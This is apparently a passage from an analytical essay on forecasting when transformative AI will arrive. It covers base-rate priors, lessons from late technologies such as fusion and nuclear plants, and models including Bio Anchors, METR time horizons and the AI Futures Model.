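If someone initially put the yearly chance of AGI at 1/2, seventy years of failure would lower their estimate to 1/72. If they started at 1/300, it would fall only to 1/370, because they already expected a long wait. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by then much below 5% in 2021 must have relied mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

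The formula also shows that it can be reasonable for a forecast date to keep moving later. The median wait is *n* + 1/*p* − 1 years, so each year without AGI lengthens that wait by one year and makes the median date two years later. Good's central date slipped at exactly that rate between 1962 and 1970.

The figure for mathematical conjectures shows the weakness of counting in years. At 1/170 a year, mathematicians should resolve about one problem from a list of 100 every 20 months. In 2026, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in six months. The old rate described what human mathematicians could do, and it stopped applying when AI began doing much of the work.

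### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow machines, so it seems wrong to give it the same weight as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore also counted trials by research effort, treating each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. A typical research field might grow by 4.3% a year, while AI research had been growing by about 11%, so on this measure a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field.

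The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 as about 40. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (159 + 300 + 39), or 8%, compared with 4% when each calendar year counts once. The faster pace adds both past failures and future trials but leaves the 300 unchanged. The 300 represents the forecaster's initial scepticism, which matters less as the number of trials grows. For someone who started with *p* at 1/2, that term is only 2, so counting by research effort changes the answer very little.

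Counting by computing power, with each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI model as a trial, gives a still higher figure. Davidson counted from the computing one dollar could buy in 1956 to that used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. Computing had also become 100 billion times cheaper, so with the higher spending the total had grown tenfold nearly 18 times. Davidson expected another 3.3 tenfold increases by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. In the $100 billion case, the years from 2020 to 2036 would make up a fifth of the period from 1956 to 2036 but contain about a quarter of the trials.

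Davidson gave slightly more weight to the lower-spending case, which turned out to be far too cautious. Spending passed that case's $100 million by 2023 with GPT-4, about 13 years early.

The answer also depends on when real attempts began. Davidson considered starting the count only when a training run used as much computing as a human brain might perform in two weeks, which he put at 10²¹ operations. GPT-3 used only about 300 times as much. On this view, the failures of the 1960s hardly count as trials, much as Papert argued in his reply to Dreyfus. Davidson's central estimate based on computing power rose from about 10% to 15%, mainly because he gave this late start half the weight.

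Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that seemed plausible gave 1% to 18%. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called it useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson can partly answer this by choosing *p* to match a longer period. For example, 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance of success in a century, and that chance stays the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But nobody can measure that 25%, and the result depends on it more than on anything else.

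The person in isolation also knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson lists this as a weakness and offers the result as a starting point for people to revise. In 2021, ignoring AI's capabilities probably made the estimated chance of AGI in the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. By late 2026, it means ignoring AI's proofs of famous conjectures, which most people would count as a reason to raise the estimate.

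### What a false alarm proves

The claim that readers should move AI dates later because earlier dates failed can be tested with the same rule that applies to benchmark surprises. False alarms lower the chance that AI is near only if they were less likely in a world where it is near than in one where it is far away. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(false alarms | AI is near) / P(false alarms | AI is far)

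Suppose a smoke alarm goes off on half of all evenings, whether or not there is a fire. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so when it rings tonight, the family learns nothing about whether the house is burning. They would be wrong to conclude that a fire is less likely than on an ordinary evening.

Current announcements about AI work in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, then hears several company leaders say it is coming soon. If the leaders would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the forecaster should raise the chance to 56%. The records of early AI and self-driving cars suggest that builders make such announcements far more often than that when they are false. If the leaders would say it 80% of the time when it was false, the forecaster should raise the chance only to about 33%.

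Past misses therefore take away most of the 26 points that the announcements added, but they don't push the estimate below the 30% it started at. Someone who switched to an earlier date because of the announcements should mostly undo that change, while someone who ignored them has nothing to correct.

Simon's missed forecasts are only weak direct evidence about how hard AI is to build. He was reasoning from a handful of programs in 1957, and would probably have said the same thing whether transformative AI was going to arrive in 2035 or 2135. Fusion's missed dates are even weaker direct evidence, because fusion would have missed them in either case. They matter only if the same forecasting habits or kinds of obstacle affect AI.

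Recent misses could count for more. If AI were close, well-informed researchers should be running into fewer unexpected obstacles than if it were a century away. Suppose a long run of missed dates in the late 2020s would be half as likely if transformative AI were coming by 2040 as if it were not. Such a run would lower the forecaster's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 30% to about 18%. But the misses would have to come from people whose forecasts depend on the evidence. Musk has given early dates for many things, and would probably have given one for AI whether or not it was close.

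### Will AI be underestimated again?

Some people now argue the opposite, that forecasters have underestimated AI for several years and so transformative AI will also come sooner than they expect. But many forecasts made since 2016 have median dates in the 2040s or later, so nobody yet knows how many of the predicted milestones will be late.

The choice of reference class matters here too. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming but not its effect on jobs and output, and that effect matters more for transformative AI. The benchmark misses also had a shared cause, so they are not independent evidence that another surprise is coming.

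Forecasters can also learn from their misses. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were about right after his misses for 2022, so moving them earlier because he had been too slow before would have made them worse. But forecasters don't always learn, and the IEA repeatedly made the mistake of forecasting flat solar sales. So before correcting a forecast for an old error, a reader should check whether the forecaster has changed method since the last miss.

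Recent underestimates are in one way better evidence about AI than fusion's missed dates, because they came with new abilities. When a model solves an open problem that people thought it couldn't, the solution is evidence about AI as well as about those people's judgment. But this evidence is easy to count twice. Someone who has already raised their estimate because Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should not raise it again just because so few people expected the proof.

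## Features that separate late arrivals from early ones

A forecaster choosing between fusion and solar power as a comparison for AI needs to know which features made fusion late and solar early, and must be able to check for them before the outcome is known. "It was harder than people thought" doesn't help, because nobody can know that until the technology is late.

### Seven questions to ask in advance

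The cases so far suggest seven features that might matter. Here each one is a question to which "yes" is the favourable answer.

- Short cycle: can the builders change the full design and learn within a year whether the change worked?
- Repeatable unit: will they make thousands of nearly identical units on the way to the goal?
- Tolerated failure: would the first users accept one failure in every hundred uses?
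- Cheap checking: once an attempt is finished, can someone find out at little cost whether it succeeded?
- Measured trend: has somebody recorded progress towards this goal for several years, and would the trend reach the goal if it continued?
- Steady money: have funders committed enough to reach the goal, or do sales pay for the work?
- Independence: can the builders reach the goal without permits or equipment that other people control?

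The table answers these questions for seven technologies, each at a date when the outcome was still open.

| | Fusion, 1976 | Self-driving cars, 2015 | Early AI, 1960 | Solar, 2015 | Sequencing, 2001 | Fission bomb, mid-1939 | AI mathematics, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cycle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Repeatable unit | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
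| Tolerated failure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap checking | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured trend | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Steady money | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total (partly = ½) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Outcome | Late | Late | Late | Early | Early | Early | Early |

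Fusion does well on tolerated failure because ordinary power stations are offline for far more than 1% of the year, and on checking because a meter shows how much electricity a plant delivers. Self-driving cars do badly on both because a crash can kill, and deadly crashes are too rare to measure cheaply. Physicists in 1939 could run laboratory experiments on uranium in weeks, but they couldn't test a bomb until factories had made the material for one. In AI mathematics, scores had been rising on problems with known answers, which is only partial progress toward solving open problems.

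The three late technologies have totals of 2 to 4, and three of the four early ones have 6 or more. The bomb is the exception, with a total below early AI's. An observer in 1939 couldn't have known that a war would soon bring the project $2 billion. By 1942 the bomb would have earned a yes on the money question, but its total would still have been only 4.5.

No single question separates late arrivals from early ones in all seven cases. If "partly" counts as yes, two of the questions classify six cases correctly. The question about a measured trend misclassifies the atomic bomb, and the one about independence misclassifies early AI.

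### How easily seven cases can mislead

Anyone who knows how the cases ended can find features that fit them. If a feature is unrelated to lateness, its seven answers are like coin tosses, but it will still sort at least six of the seven cases correctly one time in 16. A table of seven such features will contain two or more that do this well about 7% of the time. If whoever drew up the table tried twenty features and kept the best seven, that would rise to 36%.

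The answers also depend on judgement, which hindsight affects. In 2015 many engineers would have said that self-driving cars had a measured trend, citing the desert races and the test drives that followed. Someone who knows what happened next is more likely to say they didn't.

A fairer test needs many more cases, preferably ones that other people collected for their own reasons.

### Solar farms, reactors and software projects

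Bent Flyvbjerg, a management professor at Oxford, has a database of more than 16,000 large projects, from dams to Olympic Games. He and Dan Gardner reported the results in a 2023 book, which Friedemann quotes in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Solar projects went over budget by 1% on average and nuclear power plants by 120%. Nuclear plants also took 65% longer than planned, a slip ratio of 1.65. Lin gives the book's average cost overruns for wind farms (13%) and information technology projects (73%) in *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*.

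Flyvbjerg thinks repetition explains most of the difference. Builders who install the same unit hundreds of times can learn from the early ones, and can start selling electricity before they finish. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives the example of the London Array, an offshore wind farm whose 175 turbines were all running about two years after construction began. A reactor that is 95% complete produces no electricity. Japan approved its Monju reactor in 1983 and abandoned it in 2016, after spending $12 billion and, reportedly, generating electricity for one hour.

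His scheme is partly circular, though. He sorts projects by modularity and speed, then finds that modular, fast projects succeed. Finishing quickly is part of succeeding, so only modularity can be used to predict success.

Another research group found a similar ranking in a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, Hurley reports for Boston University. The average nuclear plant cost 102.5% more than planned, while solar projects often finished early or under budget. The risk of overruns rose for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Size can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear plants of all sizes overran in an earlier set of 401 power projects, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*.

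Information technology doesn't fit the table well. Programmers can test a change within a day and copy a finished program for almost nothing, so IT projects ought to do well, and most do. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises a later analysis of Flyvbjerg's data in which only 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants. But 18% of IT projects went over by more than half, and in the book's version of the data those projects overran by 447% on average. The average overrun for all IT projects was 73%, so the other 82% must have finished about 9% under budget on average.

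In that analysis, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) found that IT had the heaviest tail of 23 project types. The curve that best fits the worst IT overruns has no finite average, so a figure such as 73% could change a great deal when one more extreme overrun is added to the database. They suggest that bespoke design and hasty decisions cause these extreme overruns, although their data don't prove it. For example, a hospital group's records system may consist of familiar software, but nobody has fitted that software to the group's old equipment and working habits before.

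Managers' own descriptions of their projects support the same conclusion. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) found that each extra point managers gave their project on a ten-point uniqueness scale was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. Believing a project is unique may itself cause overruns, because people who think their project has no precedents won't look for any.

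Most of these figures are about money. A project can be over budget and on time, so they are only indirect evidence about missed dates. Where the researchers did measure time, the differences between project types were smaller. Public IT projects took 24% longer than expected on average, as Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Overspend?*

### Small units and interacting parts

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging from "granular" ones with small, cheap units, such as solar panels, to "lumpy" ones, such as nuclear plants. Technologies with cheaper units took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market. Those with smaller units also fell in cost faster as cumulative production grew, even after the researchers excluded savings from making each unit bigger.

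The relationships are loose. The price of a unit accounted for only 22% of the variation in how long technologies took to spread, and its size accounted for 33% of the variation in learning rates. Cars took the longest to spread despite being fairly small units, because people had to build roads and rearrange their lives around driving. Wilson and colleagues warn that small units can't always replace large ones. E-bikes, for example, can't replace planes for crossing the Atlantic.

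Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, explain learning rates by two other features, how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be adapted to its site. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt described a simple test of complexity. If an engineer changes one part, how many others have to change too, and does the engineer know how to change them? A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart.

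Solar panels are simple and nearly the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and differ from site to site. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), engineers can't fully simulate or test a complex plant in a laboratory, so they have to learn from plants in use. Because sites differ, some of what they learn at one doesn't apply to the next. Waymo's cars fall in between, because the company uses the same car everywhere but has to map and test each city.

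Malhotra and Schmidt admit that researchers still need a systematic way to place technologies on the two scales. Without one, someone who knows that nuclear power became more expensive may treat that as evidence that it is complex.

A mathematical model shows why connections between parts would slow learning down. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) imagine a technology made of many parts, each with its own cost. A change to any part affects *d* parts, counting itself. Engineers improve the technology by trial and error:

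1. They pick a part at random.
2. They redesign it, which gives new, random costs to all *d* parts that it affects.
3. They keep the change if those parts now cost less in total, and otherwise undo it.

After many attempts *t*, the cost *C* of the whole technology falls as follows:

*C* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. This is a learning curve, measured in attempts instead of units produced. The table uses *γ* = 1.

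| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as many |

When *d* is 1, halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt will be an improvement. When *d* is 3, halving the cost cuts that chance to an eighth of what it was, because three parts have to come out well at once. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a machine with a million parts that barely affect one another will improve faster than one with fifty parts that all affect one another.

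In the model, complexity and slow testing also make each other worse. With *d* at 3, a team that has made ten attempts will need about 10,000 to cut the cost tenfold. That takes less than three years at ten attempts a day, but about 10,000 years at one attempt a year. These numbers are not forecasts, because real engineers don't choose changes at random and fusion researchers can learn a lot from adjusting one machine. But they show how two technologies with equally good engineers can progress at very different speeds.

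Applying the model to a real technology requires counting the connections between its parts, and McNerney and colleagues note that the count depends on how finely an engineer divides the technology. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that models of this kind also leave out the exchange between science and technology. Redesign alone, for example, could not have produced an atomic bomb before chemists discovered fission.

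### Rockets, vaccines and quantum computers

Three technologies outside the table provide a small test of the seven questions. The test is far from blind, because the technologies are famous and their outcomes are largely known, but the questions still perform poorly.

Reusable rockets come out best. In about 2011, SpaceX's plan to land and reuse its boosters would have scored around 5. The company already had paying customers, and it attempted each landing only after the booster had done its part in launching the customer's satellite, so engineers could crash several boosters without losing business. NASA's Space Shuttle was also partly reusable, but it carried people on every flight, which left little room for failed experiments. According to *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022), putting a kilogram into orbit costs about 1/44 as much on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy as it did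 on the Shuttle.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared SpaceX's projects with NASA's missions. SpaceX took 49 months on average from the decision to build to completion, and NASA took 82. But all 15 SpaceX projects with schedule data were late, by an average of 40%, compared with 57% for NASA's missions, a difference that could be due to chance. SpaceX's cheaper and more repeatable designs helped it build faster, but its forecasts were about as optimistic as NASA's.

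This exposes a flaw in any list of features meant to predict lateness. At best, the features can predict how fast the work will go. Lateness also depends on the forecast date, and a forecaster who expects slow work can give a later one. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think Elon Musk sets early dates on purpose, to motivate staff and attract customers and investors, so a reader should correct his dates even for a technology that scores well on such a list.

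Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, contradict the table more directly. In March 2020, an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 would have scored about 2.5, less than self-driving cars. Regulators had never approved any mRNA vaccine for people. Its makers would have to give it to healthy people, who would tolerate very little harm, and prove it worked in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease specialist, expected a vaccine to take a year to 18 months. American regulators authorised the first one nine months later, in December, a slip ratio of about 0.6.

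The obstacles were real, but governments and companies could remove them. Regulators examined results as they came in, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials produced answers within months. By then, however, scientists had been working towards mRNA medicines for thirty years, and someone who asked the questions in 1990 would have had a better warning from them.

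The score fails in the other direction for quantum computers, which use quantum effects to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. In 2002 they would have scored about 5.5. Researchers could make and test new devices within months, planned to use thousands of identical quantum bits (qubits), and needed no permits. Anyone can check a factored number by multiplying the factors. That year, a panel of experts working for the US government set goals for 2012 that required around 50 qubits with working error correction. Google reported a 53-qubit machine in 2019, but it lacked the error correction, so the slip ratio for the full goal is more than 1.7.

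The main difficulty with quantum computers is that qubits disturb one another and errors spread through a calculation, and none of the seven questions covers this. McNerney and colleagues' model suggests that a machine whose parts interact this way would improve slowly. Adding an eighth question about interacting parts would correct the score for quantum computers, but it would be another feature chosen after the fact.

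In *Fusion power's future* (2022), the physicist Peter Turchi recalls that people used to joke that electric rocket engines, like fusion, were thirty years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use electric engines. Turchi credits frequent, quick tests, which the size and cost of fusion machines may rule out. He works for a company trying to build smaller fusion machines, so he has an interest in this explanation.

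The totals therefore predict lateness poorly. Individual questions are still useful when a forecaster can say how the feature would slow the work and whether anyone could remove it.

### Work that a computer can check

Unlike the technologies in the table, transformative AI would have to do several kinds of work, and the seven questions have different answers for each.

Mathematics and much of programming resemble solar power and sequencing because a model can make thousands of attempts a day, a computer can discard the failures, and companies have plenty of money to pay for more attempts. The results fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

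Checking is less reliable for code than for proofs, because a program can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. Ordinary computer tasks, such as filling in forms and updating customer records, are even less like mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks. The two tests aren't equally hard, so the gap between the scores means little. But an office can't accept errors in a quarter of its customer records, whereas a mathematician can discard nine bad proofs for every good one.

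### From mathematics to AI research

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

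The argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics. Researchers can measure whether a change makes a program run faster or a model score higher, and AI does well on short tasks of that kind, as its RE-Bench scores showed. If many discoveries in AI come from trying large numbers of small, measurable changes, the methods that worked on proofs should also work on AI research.

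Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth answering and which results to believe. Epoch AI tested this kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own research and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having them check their own work wouldn't solve the problem.

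GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This suggests that forecasters can't judge progress on open-ended work from benchmarks alone. However, the tasks and standards come from a single organisation, and 82% may be close to good enough.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more narrowly. Models chose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is too small to show that judgement is getting worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid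 improvement seen in mathematics.

Research judgement has no measured trend and is hard to check quickly, because people may not know for years whether a research direction was a good one. Before changing his mind, Patel discussed this problem in a June interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. They talked about why real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises, and how it can take a century to confirm that a new concept was a breakthrough.

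The time it takes to test an idea also varies within AI research. A small experiment may take an hour, but training one of the largest models takes months and costs a great deal. AI research is like mathematics if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models. If important effects appear only at full size, it is more like fusion, and faster thinking will help less.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan presented an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published three days before Patel's essay. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they consider success in mathematics weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

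Epoch's results and TASTE support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view of AI as of late 2026, but they don't show how long the gap will last. Most researchers also thought AI was decades away from solving open mathematical problems, which seemed to need judgement too. Patel's forecast would be much better supported if new models began to meet Epoch's standard on tasks they had never seen, or to approach 77% on a larger version of TASTE. If benchmark scores kept rising for another two years while results on such tests did not improve, his date for AI researchers would probably be too early.

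### Physical work and institutions

Physical work has more in common with self-driving cars. A robot that looks after patients or repairs wiring can hurt people, so the first customers will tolerate few failures. Testing happens in real time, and every building is different. Engineers can speed up some of the testing with simulations, as self-driving companies do, but they still have to check whether the simulations missed something.

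Institutions may change more slowly still. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to connect it to old records systems, satisfy regulators and insurers, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Much of this is custom IT work, which carries the risks that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities.

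Adoption doesn't always depend on institutions. An employee can start using a chatbot alone, stop the next day and check most of its answers, which helps explain why AI assisted with more work tasks by the end of 2025 than most forecasters had expected. Individual use should continue to spread quickly, while changes that require a whole organisation to work differently should take much longer. That delay can be shorter when the need is strong enough, as it was when regulators and governments moved very quickly on mRNA vaccines.

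In McNerney and colleagues' model, the part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the remaining cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. Something similar may happen with AI, where robots and research judgement are the most likely bottlenecks for machines that could do most paid work. Slow institutions could also delay a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, unless AI becomes good enough at research to find ways around them.

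## How current AI timeline models work and how they have scored

Three models have shaped much of the debate about when transformative AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model compares the computing power that AI companies can afford with the amount they might need. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and forecasters extend the trend. The AI Futures Model, from some of the people behind *AI 2027*, now relies mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each model combines a trend with a level the trend must reach. Cotra's largest error was in a trend, though critics have argued a great deal about the levels.

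### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to date transformative AI from the computing needed to train it. OpenAI had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time. Her calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computing that animal brains had done during evolution.
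2. Forecast how fast the largest training run will grow, from growth in spending and the falling price of computing.
3. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce the number of operations needed.
4. Find the year in which this growth closes the gap.

The median date in Cotra's Bio Anchors model was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the model, credits Cotra with seeing that computing power would drive progress and with roughly predicting the boom in data centres. Even the strangest anchors had little effect on the result, because the highest and lowest nearly cancelled out. Keeping only the middle anchor, a brain-sized model that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the result.

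Cotra's large error was in step 3. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data show them improving threefold a year. Growth in "effective compute" is growth in computing multiplied by growth in efficiency. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, and the actual figure was 10.7-fold.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In Cotra's model, the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI was around twelve factors of ten. The table gives the time that steady growth would take to close it. (Her own median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years.)

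| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Computing corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.4-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's main source on algorithms covered six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. The computing needed to match the 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test that they optimise for directly. The argument was sensible but moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more room to improve, than on easy ones like that image test. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress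 than on any other main part of the model.

Nobody can score a date in the 2050s yet, but the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, that date moved to 2030.

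### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's trend measures what AI can do instead of what companies spend on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
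3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and *h* is eight hours, the agent has a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task, and its 80% horizon is two hours.

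An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for eight hours or do a typical employee's day of work. The professionals METR uses to measure task length are new to each project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, and agents do worse on messier work. The horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

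### A week of work, or twelve minutes?

Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. The first three rows below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
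| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR published that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks because the old set had become unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

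A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. If the trend continues with a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a year in the summer of 2028. At the long-run pace, it would reach a year in early 2030.

Forecasts of the horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the best model's five hours and assumed growth slightly faster than the long-run trend. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already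 looked much too conservative. A working week is close to the top of her range, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

It is also unclear whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking thirty. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked. The gains of 2026 were all above thirty minutes, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

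Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam estimated from general benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining gap may exist because staff ask AI to do things nobody could do. Anthropic has not published similar data and may be further ahead.

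If the horizon on real work were always a fortieth of the horizon on METR's tasks, forecasters could still use the METR trend. The real-work horizon would double just as often and reach any given length about 19 months later at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. If that continues, extending the METR trend will help predict when AI can do tasks like METR's, but will be of little use for predicting when it can do a company's research.

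### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has a model that first estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model then simulates how automation speeds up AI research.

Its first version used the time horizon, so its developers had to choose how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the forecast date for an Automated Coder about six months closer. He had no measurement showing that one year was right. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead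 (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *u* now, the Automated Coder needs *U*, and each doubling takes *D* months, then:

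months remaining = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
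|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
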